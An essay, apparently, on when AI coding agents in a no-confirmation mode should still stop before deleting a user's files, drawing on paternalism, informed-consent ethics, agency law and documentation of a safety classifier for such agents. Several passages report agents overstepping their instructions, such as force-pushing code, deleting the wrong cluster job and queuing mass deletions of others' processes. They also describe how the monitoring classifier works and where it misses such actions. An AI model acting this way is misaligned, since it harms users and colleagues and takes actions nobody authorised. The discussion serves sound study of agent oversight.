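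Feinberg's line is easier to draw for software than Conly suggests, because the agent either carries out the deletion after the user says yes or it doesn't. A company whose agent always carries it out may ask too often, but it won't end up overruling users.

The empirical form concerns what institutions tend to do. A team that adds a question after a widely reported loss can point to the loss, but nobody reports the hours the question wastes, so the list of questions may well grow. Companies also face pressure to ask fewer questions, because users dislike interruptions, and Anthropic's change of default in August 2026 went in that direction. Conly's reply to the general worry is that every system of law can be misused, and that good paternalistic laws will help more than they hurt. That may be right about smoking, but it does little to reassure a user whose product adds questions with each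 update.

Another objection is that a check may bypass a person's reasoning instead of engaging it, a concern the philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch raise about nudges. Koralus describes a case where this seems likely, in which asking people which option they reject can produce different results from asking which they accept, even when the options and the effort are the same. A menu with "wait" already selected may work in a similar way, because it relies on the user to leave the selection alone. Telling the user that the agent found no other copy gives her a reason she can judge. The soft view therefore favours a plain question over a menu with a preselected answer.

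Sunstein would say that some influence is inevitable because every choice is framed somehow. Koralus answers that even unplanned cities have layouts, and that the existence of a frame does not justify designing one to steer people. This answer works less well for an agent. Somebody wrote the code that decides whether the deletion waits or goes ahead, so the company can't avoid responsibility by leaving things as they are. Koralus worries more about scale, since AI systems could push very many people in the same direction by framing their choices. He would prefer systems that ask questions to help people think. A confirmation that states a new fact is at least a modest example.

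Researchers also disagree about how much nudges change behaviour. In 2022 Stephanie Mertens and colleagues pooled many published experiments and found that nudges have a small to medium effect on average. Maximilian Maier and colleagues reanalysed the data and found no evidence of an average effect after correcting for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print striking results and leave out dull ones. Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos compared published trials with trials run by two nudge units in the United States, and found that the nudge units' effects were much smaller but still positive.

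Defenders can reply that an average over pension forms, cafeteria layouts and tax letters is weak evidence about any particular design. They can also say that a confirmation doesn't depend on subtle influence, because the agent holds the deletion until the user answers. The dispute matters more for features that do depend on subtle influence, such as a preselected button or a carefully worded warning. Koralus adds that some of these effects shrink with practice. Experienced traders, for instance, are less prone than most people to overvalue what they already own. If the same is true of people who use agents every day, a nudge built into the menu might affect them least.

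### A check that adapts to the user

The inequality behind asymmetric paternalism suggests asking only the people who are likely to be mistaken. In March 2026, Amazon Science's *Designing AI agents that know when to step back* described a prototype that tries to do this. A monitoring agent continuously estimates how complex and risky the task is and how comfortable the user is. When trust appears low, for example because she is a beginner or the work involves sensitive data, the system can add explanations and approval steps. It may tell her about the change, and she can cancel it. Once confidence recovers or the task ends, the settings quietly return to what they were.

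The early testers disagreed about the design. One felt visually fatigued by the amount of communication, while another liked getting suggestions about what to ask next. A third wanted some oversight of the agent's plans before it acted, but found the highest setting too annoying because it required approval for everything. Amazon Science doesn't report how many people took part or how many mistakes the extra steps prevented, so the tests are better evidence of how testers felt about the design than of whether it protects anyone.

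Letting the user cancel the extra steps fits Feinberg's requirement that she be able to rebut the presumption about her. But several participants did not notice the adjustments until someone pointed them out. Amazon Science takes this as a sign that good calibration feels seamless. Seamlessness could be a fault for a user who has waived confirmations, because she can't cancel a change she hasn't noticed and may still believe the agent is checking with her after it has stopped.

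The system also has to infer who needs help. It might mistake an expert who works slowly on medical records for a beginner. Experience also doesn't show how carefully someone considered the waiver, since a beginner might have thought harder about it than the expert. In the disk-space case, even a correct guess about experience leaves out what matters most, because a developer with ten years' practice knows no more than a novice about which folder the agent has just picked.

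## Overrides that are not about protecting users from themselves

The arguments for honouring the waiver and for a soft check both assume that the agent asks about the photographs for the developer's own good. But it can have other reasons to stop: the developer may never have asked for this deletion, the agent may have misread what is on the disk, the files may belong to somebody else, or the company behind the agent may be unwilling to do that kind of work for anyone. On the third position, these reasons justify many overrides without any claim that the developer judges her own interests badly. But a company that does think she judges them badly could use any of these reasons as a pretext.

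### Giving up questions is not agreeing to every outcome

In *Rethinking informed consent in bioethics* (2007), Manson and O'Neill describe consent as a way of waiving particular obligations, prohibitions and rights. Surgeons normally must not cut people open. A patient who consents to having her appendix removed waives that prohibition for that operation only, so the surgeon may not also take out her gall bladder.

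In *Some limits of informed consent*, O'Neill calls consent a propositional attitude, which means that, like hope, it is directed at something under a description. Such attitudes are intransitive, so they don't automatically extend to whatever that thing involves or causes. Someone can hope for rain without hoping for the flooded cellar it will cause.

A developer who tells an agent to free disk space has not thereby consented to losing her photographs, even if deleting them would free space. By waiving confirmations, she changed how the agent proceeds, not what the task is. With confirmations on, the agent would have needed her approval both because the product requires it for every deletion and because her request didn't cover the photographs. Full-auto removes only the first reason, so the agent still needs her approval to delete them.

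If the user named the folder to delete, her request covers the deletion, and scope gives the agent no reason to stop. If she asked only for more disk space, an agent that asks before deleting the folder is checking what she authorized, and it would have the same reason to check if her judgment were perfect. Many real requests fall between these cases. If she writes "delete whatever I don't need from before 2020", photographs from 2015 fit the dates, but she has left the agent to decide what she needs, and its decision might still astonish her.

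The scope of a user's consent to full-auto can't depend on her listing every step in advance. Manson and O'Neill argue that consent can never be fully specific or explicit, and that more specific consent is not always ethically better. A forty-step job includes steps she has never thought about, such as creating temporary folders, and full-auto would be useless if it covered only the steps she had named.

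Accepting the risk of a bad choice is different from authorising that choice, although a supporter of the first position could point out that the user accepted the risk knowingly. Someone who lends her car to a careless friend accepts that he may dent it, but still expects him to brake if he sees a wall. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the first time a user starts an interactive session with Claude Code's most permissive mode enabled, she must accept responsibility for actions that the agent takes without permission checks. That may settle who bears the loss of the photographs, but it doesn't mean that the user asked the agent to delete them.

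The comparison with the friend is weaker at night, because he loses nothing by braking, while the developer loses her results if the job halts. The agent should then set the deletion aside and continue with the rest of the job, as it would under a soft check.

### What the user's words cover

In auto mode, the classifier has to decide whether the user authorised each action it reviews, not just whether the action relates to her goal. Anthropic instructs it to treat everything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and to treat "can we fix this?" as a question, not an order.

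According to Anthropic's configuration guide, a user can clear most blocks on destructive actions by directly describing the exact action. For example, "force-push this branch" authorises a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of a code project, but "clean up the repo" does not. The classifier also enforces limits the user states. If she writes "wait until I review before deploying", it blocks deployment until she says otherwise, even if the agent concludes that she has finished her review.

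In March 2026, Anthropic published results from testing the classifier on 52 overeager actions, in which an agent tries to serve the user's goal but goes further than the user would approve. The actions came from real sessions in which an employee had denied the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The classifier let through 17 percent of them, or about nine.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, it treated "Clean up the PR" as consent to a force-push, though the user hadn't mentioned one and people can tidy a pull request (a set of proposed code changes) without one. In other cases, it treated the user's approval of one action as standing permission for similar ones. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits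 outweighed its drawbacks.

Users can also be clear about the action and vague about its target. In another of Anthropic's examples, a user said "cancel my job". The agent searched a computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The user had authorised a cancellation, but perhaps not of that job, which might have belonged to someone else. Anthropic designed auto mode to block actions like this.

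With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. The cases also come from one company's staff and are in the set because somebody objected to them, so they can't be used to measure how often agents exceed their instructions. They still show that the scope problem arises in ordinary work and that recognising a dangerous command is often the easier part.

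Anthropic also tried a classifier that received the agent's commands but not the user's messages. It let through the fewest dangerous actions of the versions tested, but it blocked actions that users had clearly requested. Even if such an override prevents many accidents, it can't be defended as an attempt to respect the limits of the user's request, because it ignores what the user said.

### When general authority includes a drastic act

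Courts have long had to decide how far a general permission reaches. In agency law, an agent acts on behalf of someone else, the principal. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006) summarises the American rules. Section 2.02, reprinted with examples in Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), gives an agent authority to do what the principal designated or implied, and whatever is necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives as the agent reasonably understands them.

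A man hired to drive a package across the country may charge petrol to the person who hired him. An agent hired to buy rare books may sign a purchase contract. But he may not sign it if the seller is his client's old school enemy and has added a clause sending all claims about bullying at school to arbitration, a private process that replaces a trial.

A comment on section 2.02 deals with drastic acts. As the Supreme Court of Kentucky's *Ping v. Beverly Enterprises, Inc* (2012) quotes it, the consequences of an act can cast doubt on whether the principal authorised it, even if her instructions left room for discretion. Three kinds of act should lead a reasonable agent to believe that she did not:

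- crimes and torts (wrongs for which people can sue);
- acts that offer her no prospect of economic advantage;
- lawful acts whose legal consequences are significant and separate from the transaction she directed.

In that case, Alma Duncan had given her daughter a power of attorney to perform "any, all, and every act and thing whatsoever" that was necessary on her behalf. After Duncan had a stroke, her daughter moved her into a nursing home and signed a stack of papers without reading them. One was an optional agreement to take disputes to arbitration instead of court. The Supreme Court of Kentucky held that the daughter had no authority to sign it. The power of attorney mainly covered property, money and medical care, and the court limited its general phrases to acts that those matters required.

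By similar reasoning, "act without asking" covers only what the developer's task requires. Emptying a cache is covered, as buying petrol would be. Deleting the only copy of her photographs is permanent, and hardly necessary if the agent could have freed the disk space elsewhere. This is only an analogy, since these rules govern people and the comment is about legal consequences. Still, an agent with good reason to doubt its authority can ask, and asking does not imply that the principal is foolish.

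Later litigation in Kentucky limits this argument. The state's highest court had begun to require that a power of attorney clearly mention the right to go to court before an agent could sign that right away. In 2017 the US Supreme Court rejected that rule because it conflicted with a federal law that requires courts to treat arbitration agreements like other contracts.

When part of the case returned to Kentucky, the state's Supreme Court explained in *Kindred Nursing Centers Limited Partnership v. Wellner* (2017) that one of the disputed documents did authorise the agreement. The document never mentioned courts or arbitration, but it gave the agent power over all the principal's affairs "in any possible way".

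A broad enough grant can therefore include a drastic act, which is awkward for a company that advertises full-auto in sweeping terms. In a table of modes, Anthropic describes what its most permissive mode runs without asking with the single word "everything". It seems to me that the word describes which actions run without a question, not which tasks the user has set. But Anthropic chose the word, so it is in a poor position to insist on a narrow meaning afterwards.

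### Mistakes by the agent

One of the checks that remain in that mode applies to commands that would delete a critical location, such as the whole disk or the user's home directory. Anthropic explains that it "guards against model error". Suppose the agent writes a command to delete everything inside a folder and stores the folder's name in a variable, which the computer replaces with the name when the command runs. If the variable is empty, the command starts deleting from the top of the disk. Nobody chose that result. The user wanted to empty one folder, so stopping the command doesn't override any decision she made.

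Anthropic lists four sources of dangerous actions: honest mistakes of this sort, overeagerness, a model that pursues a goal of its own, and prompt injection. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a file or web page that the agent reads, and the agent follows them. The developer's waiver was for her own agent working on her own task, so it doesn't cover a command that serves an attacker.

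The classifier's design also suggests that it is mainly a check on the agent. It reads the agent's commands, and it reads the user's messages as evidence of what she wants. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve something.

Distrust of the agent can still become distrust of the user, because a user who turns on full-auto has decided how far to trust the agent. Suppose the developer says, "I know it deletes the wrong thing now and then, and I want it to run anyway." If the company keeps asking her to confirm actions because agents are unreliable in general, it is replacing her estimate of the risk with its own. The company may have better data than she does, but that is an argument for a soft check, and the company has to answer the objections to soft checks.

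The situation is different if something has gone wrong in the current run. If an agent expected a folder of installation files and found family photographs, it has evidence of a specific mistake that the developer could not have considered when she chose the full-auto setting.

A check against error should also end once someone has removed the error. In auto mode, the classifier blocks some forced deletions when the target is a variable it can't resolve. According to Anthropic, the block clears if the user names the exact path or the agent reruns the command with the path written out. This fits the stated purpose well, because the doubt was about what the command would delete.

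Model error explains the check on critical locations less well. The documentation lists no exemption for a location the user named herself, so if a developer tells the agent to erase her home directory, the software will still ask her to confirm, even in the most permissive mode. A fixed rule that checks only the command can't distinguish a deletion she requested from one the agent attempted by mistake, so asking once is defensible. If the software refused after she had confirmed the path, model error would no longer explain the refusal.

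### People who have waived nothing

The developer's colleagues keep photographs in the shared folder, and they never turned on full-auto. Medicine has unusually strict consent requirements, but even there an exception exists for other people's safety. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* says that substantial interventions without valid consent are impermissible "absent severe jeopardy for third parties". If danger to others can sometimes outweigh a patient's refusal, a user's preference for fewer questions can hardly justify imposing losses on people who never agreed to them.

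Agents sometimes act on things that other people may depend on. Anthropic describes a long session on its own systems in which Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods, the units in which a cluster runs software, and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs running on hundreds of processors. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. Anthropic doesn't say whose jobs these were, but if colleagues had started them, the user's tolerance for risk would have been irrelevant.

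Some of auto mode's rules closely match the interests of people other than the user. By default, the classifier lets the agent delete the exact jobs it created earlier in the session, but blocks changes to a shared cluster that go beyond what the user named, such as a command that also affects other users' jobs.

Harm to others is an easy reason to stretch, because almost anything a person does affects somebody. The developer's children might one day want the photographs, and her employer might prefer that she not be upset. Mill addressed a similar difficulty in *On Liberty* by arguing that conduct stops being purely personal when it breaks a definite obligation to an identifiable person. Deleting a colleague's files without permission breaks such an obligation, but the developer can delete her own photographs without breaking one unless she has promised them to someone.

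A company that justifies overrides as protecting other people should make its rule depend on whose files are affected. If the agent asks for confirmation just as insistently before deleting a private folder or a disposable container, concern for colleagues can't explain those requests. The developer may also have authority over other people's files. An administrator whose job is to clear the shared disk shouldn't have to defend each deletion, although the agent may reasonably need to know that this is her job.

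### Declining to help

A builder can turn down a demolition job without claiming to know what is good for the owner. The American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Agency gives human agents a similar freedom. Under section 3.10, an agent can end his own authority by telling the principal that he renounces it, whatever the two had agreed, though he may still owe her something for breaking a promise. While he remains her agent, section 8.09 requires him to stay within his authority and obey her lawful instructions.

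These rules allow him to resign openly, but not to keep the job and quietly do something else. By analogy, an agent that tells the developer it won't delete the folder is in a better position than one that skips the folder and reports that the task is finished. It should also tell her early. If a builder declines before work starts, the owner can hire someone else, but walking away with the roof off causes a problem that an early refusal would not.

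With software, it is usually the company that built it or an employer that configured it that declines. For example, auto mode has a standing rule against sending code or secrets outside, and organisations can add similar rules, according to Anthropic's configuration guide. A company may have its own reasons for refusing to take part in such transfers, and an employer may want to protect its data.

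The freedom to decline is more persuasive if the company announced the limit in advance and the user has another way to act.

However, someone can have a right to refuse and still refuse for paternalistic reasons. A shopkeeper may be within his rights not to sell a man cigarettes, but he is being paternalistic if he refuses because he thinks the man will regret smoking them. In the case of the named folder, the claim to be declining a kind of work is also hard to believe, because the agent deletes files all day. If it refuses only when the developer seems likely to miss the files, the company is objecting to her choice.

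### If the user had named this very act

The scope argument may be too easy to invoke. No consent is fully specific, so a designer who expects the developer to regret a deletion can always find a detail she didn't specify. If she named the folder, the designer can ask whether she knew the wedding pictures were in it, and if she mentioned the pictures, whether she said "permanently". The designer can therefore present any override as a matter of scope, even one meant to protect her from herself.

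People can also disagree in good faith about what the wording of a permission covers. In *Kindred*, the Supreme Court of Kentucky considered a second document, which let an agent make contracts "of every nature" relating to the principal's property. The court held, by four votes to three, that this did not cover an arbitration agreement signed at admission to a nursing home.

The best test I know of is to ask whether the agent would still stop if the user had explicitly requested the act and acknowledged the fact that caused the stop. Suppose the developer had written, "Delete the Photos folder. I know there is no other copy." If the agent would then go ahead, its earlier question was about scope. If it would still stop, the company needs a different justification.

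The test gives different results in different versions of the disk-space case. If the agent picked the photographs itself, it should go ahead once the user has named them. If the folder is shared, the agent may still have to stop, because naming her colleagues' files gives her no authority over them. If the agent has evidence that the path is wrong, it may ask once more, but it should accept her answer. If the folder is hers, the path is correct and the company deletes files for everyone else, the company's only reason to ask again is that it thinks she may be making a mistake. That is paternalism, perhaps of the soft and defensible kind, and the company should defend it as such.

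Anthropic describes a block on code changes that would send secrets outside a project when an automated process later runs them. To clear the block, the user must name that effect, and asking for the change to go through is not enough. This is reasonable if the user might not have noticed the effect. But a company could demand wording so precise that hardly anyone would produce it without coaching, and the rule would then be a refusal in practice. A fairer standard is whether an ordinary listener who knew the same facts would understand the user to be asking for that effect.

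Passing the test doesn't make an override worthwhile. An agent that stopped at every step the developer hadn't mentioned would pass each time, because it would always go ahead once she named the step. But she would have to answer as many questions as she did before turning on full-auto.

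## What informed-consent ethics requires of a waiver

A user must have given a valid waiver before anyone can say which acts it covers. Doctors have long faced the same problem, because many patients tell them to do what they think best without asking. Medical law and ethics accept some of these instructions and reject others. Their tests can help with agents, though losing a folder is different from having an operation, and a software company's role is different from a doctor's.

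### What makes consent valid

In *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), the bioethicists Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp define informed consent as autonomous authorisation. A patient who authorises an operation makes the decision her own and gives the doctor permission to carry it out, rather than just going along with the doctor. Faden and Beauchamp distinguish this from consent in an institutional sense, which a patient gives whenever she meets the hospital's rules, usually by signing a form. Someone who signs without reading gives only institutional consent, while a thoughtful fifteen-year-old may autonomously authorise an operation that the rules don't let her consent to.

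*Informed Consent: II. Meaning and Elements* sets out seven elements into which Beauchamp and the philosopher James Childress divide consent. Two of them are the doctor's recommendation of a plan and the patient's decision in favour of it. The others apply more directly to a user who turns on full-auto:

- competence, the ability to understand the choice and make it;
- voluntariness in deciding;
- disclosure of the material facts by the other party;
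- understanding of what the other party disclosed;
- authorisation of the plan.

Most people who turn on full-auto are competent to do so, though a child who borrows a parent's laptop may not be. Their choice is also rarely involuntary. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers define coercion roughly as a threat to make someone seriously worse off unless she consents, and nobody threatens the developer. But there are weaker pressures. Claude Code adds the answer "Yes, and switch to auto mode" to some of its questions about commands, according to Anthropic's documentation. A user who picks it at her thirtieth question of the morning has chosen freely, but she may have been thinking more about the questions than about the mode.

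Courts have argued mostly about disclosure. In 1964 a California surgeon operated on Ralph Cobbs for an ulcer after explaining the operation but none of its risks. Cobbs bled from an injury to his spleen, which happens in about 5 percent of such operations. He lost the spleen, developed another ulcer and eventually lost half his stomach. Mosk (1972), in *Cobbs v. Grant*, wrote for the Supreme Court of California that a doctor must disclose whatever is material to the patient's decision, and that other doctors' usual practice doesn't determine what is material. The doctor need not give a "mini-course in medical science", or mention minor risks of common procedures when it is common knowledge that they rarely occur. Mosk gives the example of a blood test, which can in theory cause an abscess, a clot in the lung or death.

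By this standard, the maker of an agent has to tell the user that in full-auto the agent may permanently delete files she never mentioned, since that could easily change her decision. Saying that agents sometimes make mistakes would not be enough, because most people would take that to mean mistakes in the work they asked for. The maker doesn't have to list every command that full-auto allows.

### Declining to know and declining to decide

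Mosk also lists defences for a doctor who said too little, and one is that the patient asked not to hear the risks. Similarly, Article 10 of the Oviedo Convention, a European treaty on human rights and medicine, protects people who do not wish to know about their own health. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Convention for the protection of Human Rights* (1997), which comments on the treaty but is not an authoritative reading of it, gives the example of a patient who can validly consent to having a cyst removed without wanting to know what kind it is.

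The Council of Europe adds that a wish not to be informed does not remove the need for consent. The patient with the cyst has declined some facts, but she has still decided to have the operation. Asking the doctor to make the decision goes further, and Smith, in *The Vagaries of Informed Consent*, thinks doctors should sometimes agree to it. In Smith's view, a doctor would be failing in his profession if he refused to decide for a patient who could not face the choice and asked him to make it. He should then give the patient the same chance to express her own values that he would want for himself.

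According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, bioethicists are usually less willing to accept a general instruction to do whatever the doctor thinks appropriate than a "waiveable waiver". In a waiveable waiver, the patient asks the doctor to spare her the details, or to decide for her, until she says otherwise.

A developer who turns on full-auto gives up both hearing about each action and deciding on it, but a product could separate the two. The agent might report each deletion as it happens without waiting for an answer, which would suit someone who wants to know but not to decide, or it might hold the reports until morning. Even the right not to know has limits in medicine, because a doctor may have reason to tell a patient about a disease the patient could still prevent. Similarly, an agent that notices the developer's disk is failing should probably tell her, whatever she said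 about interruptions, and it can do so without stopping work.

Medicine also treats refusals differently from permissions. If a patient refuses a safe and useful operation because he has misunderstood the facts, and there is no time to correct him, doctors still may not operate on him by force, according to the encyclopedia. A poorly informed refusal can therefore protect a patient even though equally poorly informed consent would not authorize treatment. A user who turns on full-auto is both refusing questions and permitting actions. If the developer understood little when she turned it on, her refusal may still be a reason to let her sleep, but her permission is a bad reason to delete the photographs. An agent can respect both by leaving the folder alone and carrying on with the rest of the job.

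### How much a person must know to stop being told

Smith reports a stricter view from the philosopher Terrance McConnell, who argues that doctors need not comply when a patient asks them to withhold information, because a waiver is valid only if it is voluntary and informed. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* likewise holds that a person who consents must understand what she is authorising. Taken literally, this requirement would defeat the purpose of waiving information, because a patient would have to hear the risks before she could decline to hear them.

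One solution is to require only general knowledge. A patient can know that an operation carries serious risks, that the choice is hers, and that her doctor will answer any question, without knowing what the risks are. The patient with the cyst knew that a surgeon would cut it out. For full-auto, the user should know that the agent will act without asking, which files and accounts it can reach, that some of its actions may be permanent, and how to stop it. She doesn't need to know in advance which specific actions it will take.

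A fair objection to a bare warning is that nobody can weigh a risk without some idea of its size, and 5 percent is very different from one in a million. If a company has measured how often its agent destroys things that users wanted, it should publish the figure. If it hasn't, it can say so, so that users who accept the risk at least know that its size is unknown.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who holds that what often matters is whether a person had the opportunity to choose well, even if she failed to use it. A user who closes a short, clear notice unread has less to complain about than one who never saw it. But according to the encyclopedia, a doctor who discovers that a patient has misunderstood a crucial risk should make some effort to explain it again. A company whose own research shows that most users misread a notice is in the same position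 and can't keep relying on having displayed it.

### Broad consent to research that nobody has planned

Hospitals and universities store blood and tissue for studies that do not exist yet. Researchers cannot describe those studies to donors in advance, so ordinary informed consent would require contacting each donor again before every study. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that since 2018, US federal regulations have let donors agree to future research without consenting to each study.

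The regulations, known as the Common Rule, attach conditions to this broad consent. Researchers must describe the types of research well enough for a reasonable person to expect the studies that follow. They must also say how long they may keep and use the samples, which can be indefinitely. Unless they intend to report back, they must tell the donor that she won't hear about particular studies and that she might have refused some of them. If she refuses broad consent, an ethics board can't later waive the need for her consent to research on her identifiable samples.

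The warning that she might have refused some of the studies would work well in software. A notice could tell the user that the agent will do things without telling her first, including some she would have refused. If she reads this and goes ahead, she has accepted that her general permission covers some actions she wouldn't want, so she can't easily claim later that an unwelcome action surprised her. The condition about types of research also matters. A user who lets an agent work on her code would expect it to rewrite project files, but hardly to sort through her photographs.

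Donors risk less than the developer, however. Their main risk is losing privacy, while hers is losing something she values. Ethics boards also still protect donors by reviewing much of the research. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode similarly reviews actions the user will never see. The most permissive mode has no such reviewer, so the user's own agreement has to justify much more.

### Do-not-resuscitate orders before surgery

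A do-not-resuscitate order tells doctors not to try to restart a patient's heart or breathing. Some patients with such an order still need operations. A woman with terminal cancer, for example, may want a surgeon to clear a blocked bowel so that she can spend her last weeks in less pain. Hospitals used to suspend the order automatically when a patient entered the operating theatre, for practical reasons. Anaesthetists routinely put a tube in the patient's airway, breathe for her and support her blood pressure, all of which would count as resuscitation on a ward. Also, when a heart stops under anaesthesia, it is often because of something the doctors did, and they can often restart it.

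In 1993 the American Society of Anesthesiologists adopted guidelines against automatically suspending do-not-resuscitate orders during surgery, on the grounds that doing so may not respect the patient's right to decide for herself. The American College of Surgeons took a similar position the next year and recommended "required reconsideration", in which the doctors discuss the order with the patient before the operation. She can suspend it completely, accept some procedures and refuse others (drugs but not chest compressions, for example), or describe her goals and leave the doctors to judge. If she chooses the last option, she might ask them to treat a problem that they can quickly reverse but not one likely to leave her on a ventilator. She and the doctors also agree on when the original order will apply again.

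The discussion is compulsory, but it doesn't have to change the order. Under the guidelines, an anaesthetist who can't accept the patient's limits should withdraw and help find a colleague who can.

Two simple policies for agents resemble the ones that these guidelines replaced or avoided. One is to quietly turn confirmations back on whenever a task looks dangerous, which treats the waiver as hospitals once treated the order. The other is to apply last month's waiver to tonight's job without asking the user, on the assumption that nothing relevant has changed. Required reconsideration suggests talking to the user before the run, while she is still there. At eleven at night, the agent could tell her that clearing the disk may involve deleting personal files and that it won't be able to reach her later. She could allow any deletion, rule out certain folders or give a goal, such as deleting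 only what she could download again or rebuild.

At eleven, the agent might not know that the photographs exist. A goal would still help when it finds them, because they have no backup and she could not download them again. If agents asked for reconsideration before every run, users might start to click through it without thinking. Hospitals hold the discussion when an operation makes the old order a poor guide, and agents could similarly reserve it for runs that differ from what the user had in mind, such as the first long job outside a project folder.

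### Commitments that bind a later self

Advance directives, in which people write down how doctors should treat them if they lose the ability to decide, are the most familiar commitments of this kind. Article 9 of the Oviedo Convention requires doctors to take such wishes into account, but the Council of Europe explains that doctors need not always follow them. If a patient wrote her instructions long ago and medicine has since advanced, the doctor should check as far as possible that the instructions fit the present situation and are still valid.

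Software changes faster than medicine, so a user who waived confirmations when her agent could edit text files may now be running a version that can also send email and manage servers. *Evaluating the quality of informed consent and contemporary clinical practices* makes the related point that a change in circumstances can undo a patient's consent to ordinary treatment if nobody tells her about the change and obtains her approval. When an update greatly extends what the agent can do, it makes sense for the software to ask the user, the next time she starts it, whether she still wants full-auto.

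An advance directive normally takes effect only when the patient can no longer decide. While she can, her present wishes prevail, and she may withdraw consent at any time. The sleeping developer doesn't fit neatly into either case. A doctor with an important question would wake the patient, but the developer has asked her agent not to disturb her. In an emergency, doctors may treat a patient they can't consult, but the Council of Europe limits this to necessary treatment that cannot be delayed. Deleting old photographs would rarely meet that standard, because it can almost always wait until the developer wakes.

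The right to withdraw consent has limits too. A patient who changes her mind during an operation may be refused if stopping would seriously endanger her. Likewise, a developer who interrupts an agent while it is moving a database might be better off if it first finished or undid the step. The agent should tell her so and let her decide, because she is awake and stopping would not endanger her life.

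Some commitments are meant to hold even if the person later objects. In a Ulysses contract, someone with a recurring mental illness may ask doctors to treat her during a future episode even if she refuses at the time. A few legal systems, including the Dutch, give these contracts legal effect. The contracts make people uneasy because doctors end up using force on someone who is saying no.

Users can also make milder commitments to keep some checks in place. According to Anthropic, a user can write a rule that makes Claude Code ask before running certain commands, and the rule still applies in the most permissive mode. A developer who knows that she gets careless late at night could write one for deletions. The rule then interrupts her when she would rather continue, but it isn't paternalistic, because she consented to it in advance. She can also remove it whenever she likes, so it binds her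 much less tightly than the mast bound Ulysses. A limit she only mentions in conversation is less secure, because Claude Code may lose it when it condenses a long session to save space.

### A dialog that appears once

These cases suggest five questions to ask about any full-auto setting:

- What did the company tell the user before she relied on it?
- Did she choose it, or did she merely leave it as she found it?
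- How long does her choice last?
- How easily can she take it back?
- Can she confirm it before a run, so that nobody has to ask her during one?

The acceptance dialog for Claude Code's most permissive mode does well on choice. The mode starts only if someone has enabled it, often by typing a command that includes the word "dangerously". The program then closes unless the user accepts responsibility for what the agent does without permission checks. Starting the mode therefore takes two deliberate actions, which are better evidence of a decision than most software settings provide.

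The consent is weaker on duration. Anthropic explains that the software saves the acceptance and never shows the dialog again. A developer who accepted in March, while experimenting in an empty project, would not be asked again in October when she pointed the agent at her home directory. She chooses the mode again each session if she starts it by typing the command, but a single entry in her personal settings file covers all later sessions. The dialog doesn't appear in runs without a live user, such as scheduled jobs, so someone who uses the agent only for those may never have seen it.

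A user at the keyboard can easily withdraw her waiver by changing the mode with a shortcut. She has to use the control, because Anthropic warns that asking the agent in chat to change the mode doesn't work. A patient, by contrast, can withdraw consent by saying so.

Claude Code also has something close to required reconsideration. In plan mode, the agent proposes a plan before acting, and the user can edit, reject or approve it. If she has enabled the most permissive mode, one of her options approves the plan and turns off further prompts "for this session". That ties her waiver to a job she has just read about. But when the most permissive mode is available, the software only instructs the agent not to make changes during planning, instead of enforcing the ban as it usually does, so the agent could make changes before she has approved the plan.

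The saved acceptance is thus decent evidence that the user wanted no questions on the day she gave it, but it becomes weaker as her work and the software change. This is a reason to ask her again at the start of a run, but a poor reason to stop the run at two in the morning, because the company could have asked her when the run began at eleven.

### A mode the user never chose

Another case is a developer whose sessions open in auto mode only because that is the default on her plan. The first time this happens, she sees a notice with a link to the documentation. If she works in a terminal, the notice appears once, at the top of the session. She closes it without reading it and asks the agent to free disk space.

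Medicine accepts silent consent. A patient who sees the needle and holds out her arm has agreed to a blood test, and the Council of Europe says consent to routine acts is often implicit, as long as the person is sufficiently informed. That patient can see what is about to happen, but the developer has only started work, as she would have in any mode. Her silence is weak evidence of consent and even weaker evidence that she has given up protection. *Noble Humbug?*, a study of the rules on giving patients placebos, quotes Swiss health office guidance that lets doctors leave out information when patients explicitly waive it, and closing a notice is not an explicit waiver.

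If the agent stops to ask this developer about her photographs, it isn't overriding a waiver, therefore, because she hasn't made one. She would more naturally complain that it acts without asking. Auto mode partly addresses that complaint, since by default the classifier blocks the irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session. Such a block needs much less justification in a mode that people have by default than in one they sought out, and a company that uses the same rules in both modes should not assume that the same justification will work for both.

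After a few months, the developer may have learned what the default mode does, seen its name in the status bar every day and decided that she likes it. She has then chosen it about as deliberately as people choose most of their habits. The software can't distinguish her from someone who has never noticed the status bar, because their settings are identical. Asking users once, after a few weeks, whether they want the mode would distinguish the two and would take each of them a few seconds.

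She may also find it harder to leave the default than she expects. One keystroke returns a terminal session to Manual mode, but Anthropic says her next session will follow the default again unless she edits a settings file or starts it with a special option. In the company's VS Code extension, Manual mode stays on once she picks it. A patient who tells her doctor that she wants to hear about everything shouldn't have to repeat it the next day.

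An employer can also make the choice, because an administrator can set the starting mode for a whole organisation. The employer may be entitled to accept risks to its own files, but this does not mean that an employee has agreed to risks to the family photographs on her work laptop. She could, however, avoid the problem by keeping them elsewhere.

### Where medicine is a poor guide

Mosk bases a doctor's duty to disclose on the patient's "abject dependence upon and trust in" the physician, which creates obligations beyond those of an ordinary commercial bargain. A developer may understand her computer better than anyone at the company that makes the agent, and so may need less explanation than a patient does. However, a doctor's duties also make it reasonable for patients to tell him to do what he thinks best. He has trained for years, must act in the patient's interest, and can lose his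 licence. An agent faces no comparable penalty, and its maker may have asked the user to accept responsibility in advance. Without a doctor's duty of care, there is therefore less reason to require long disclosures, but also less reason to trust a blanket waiver.

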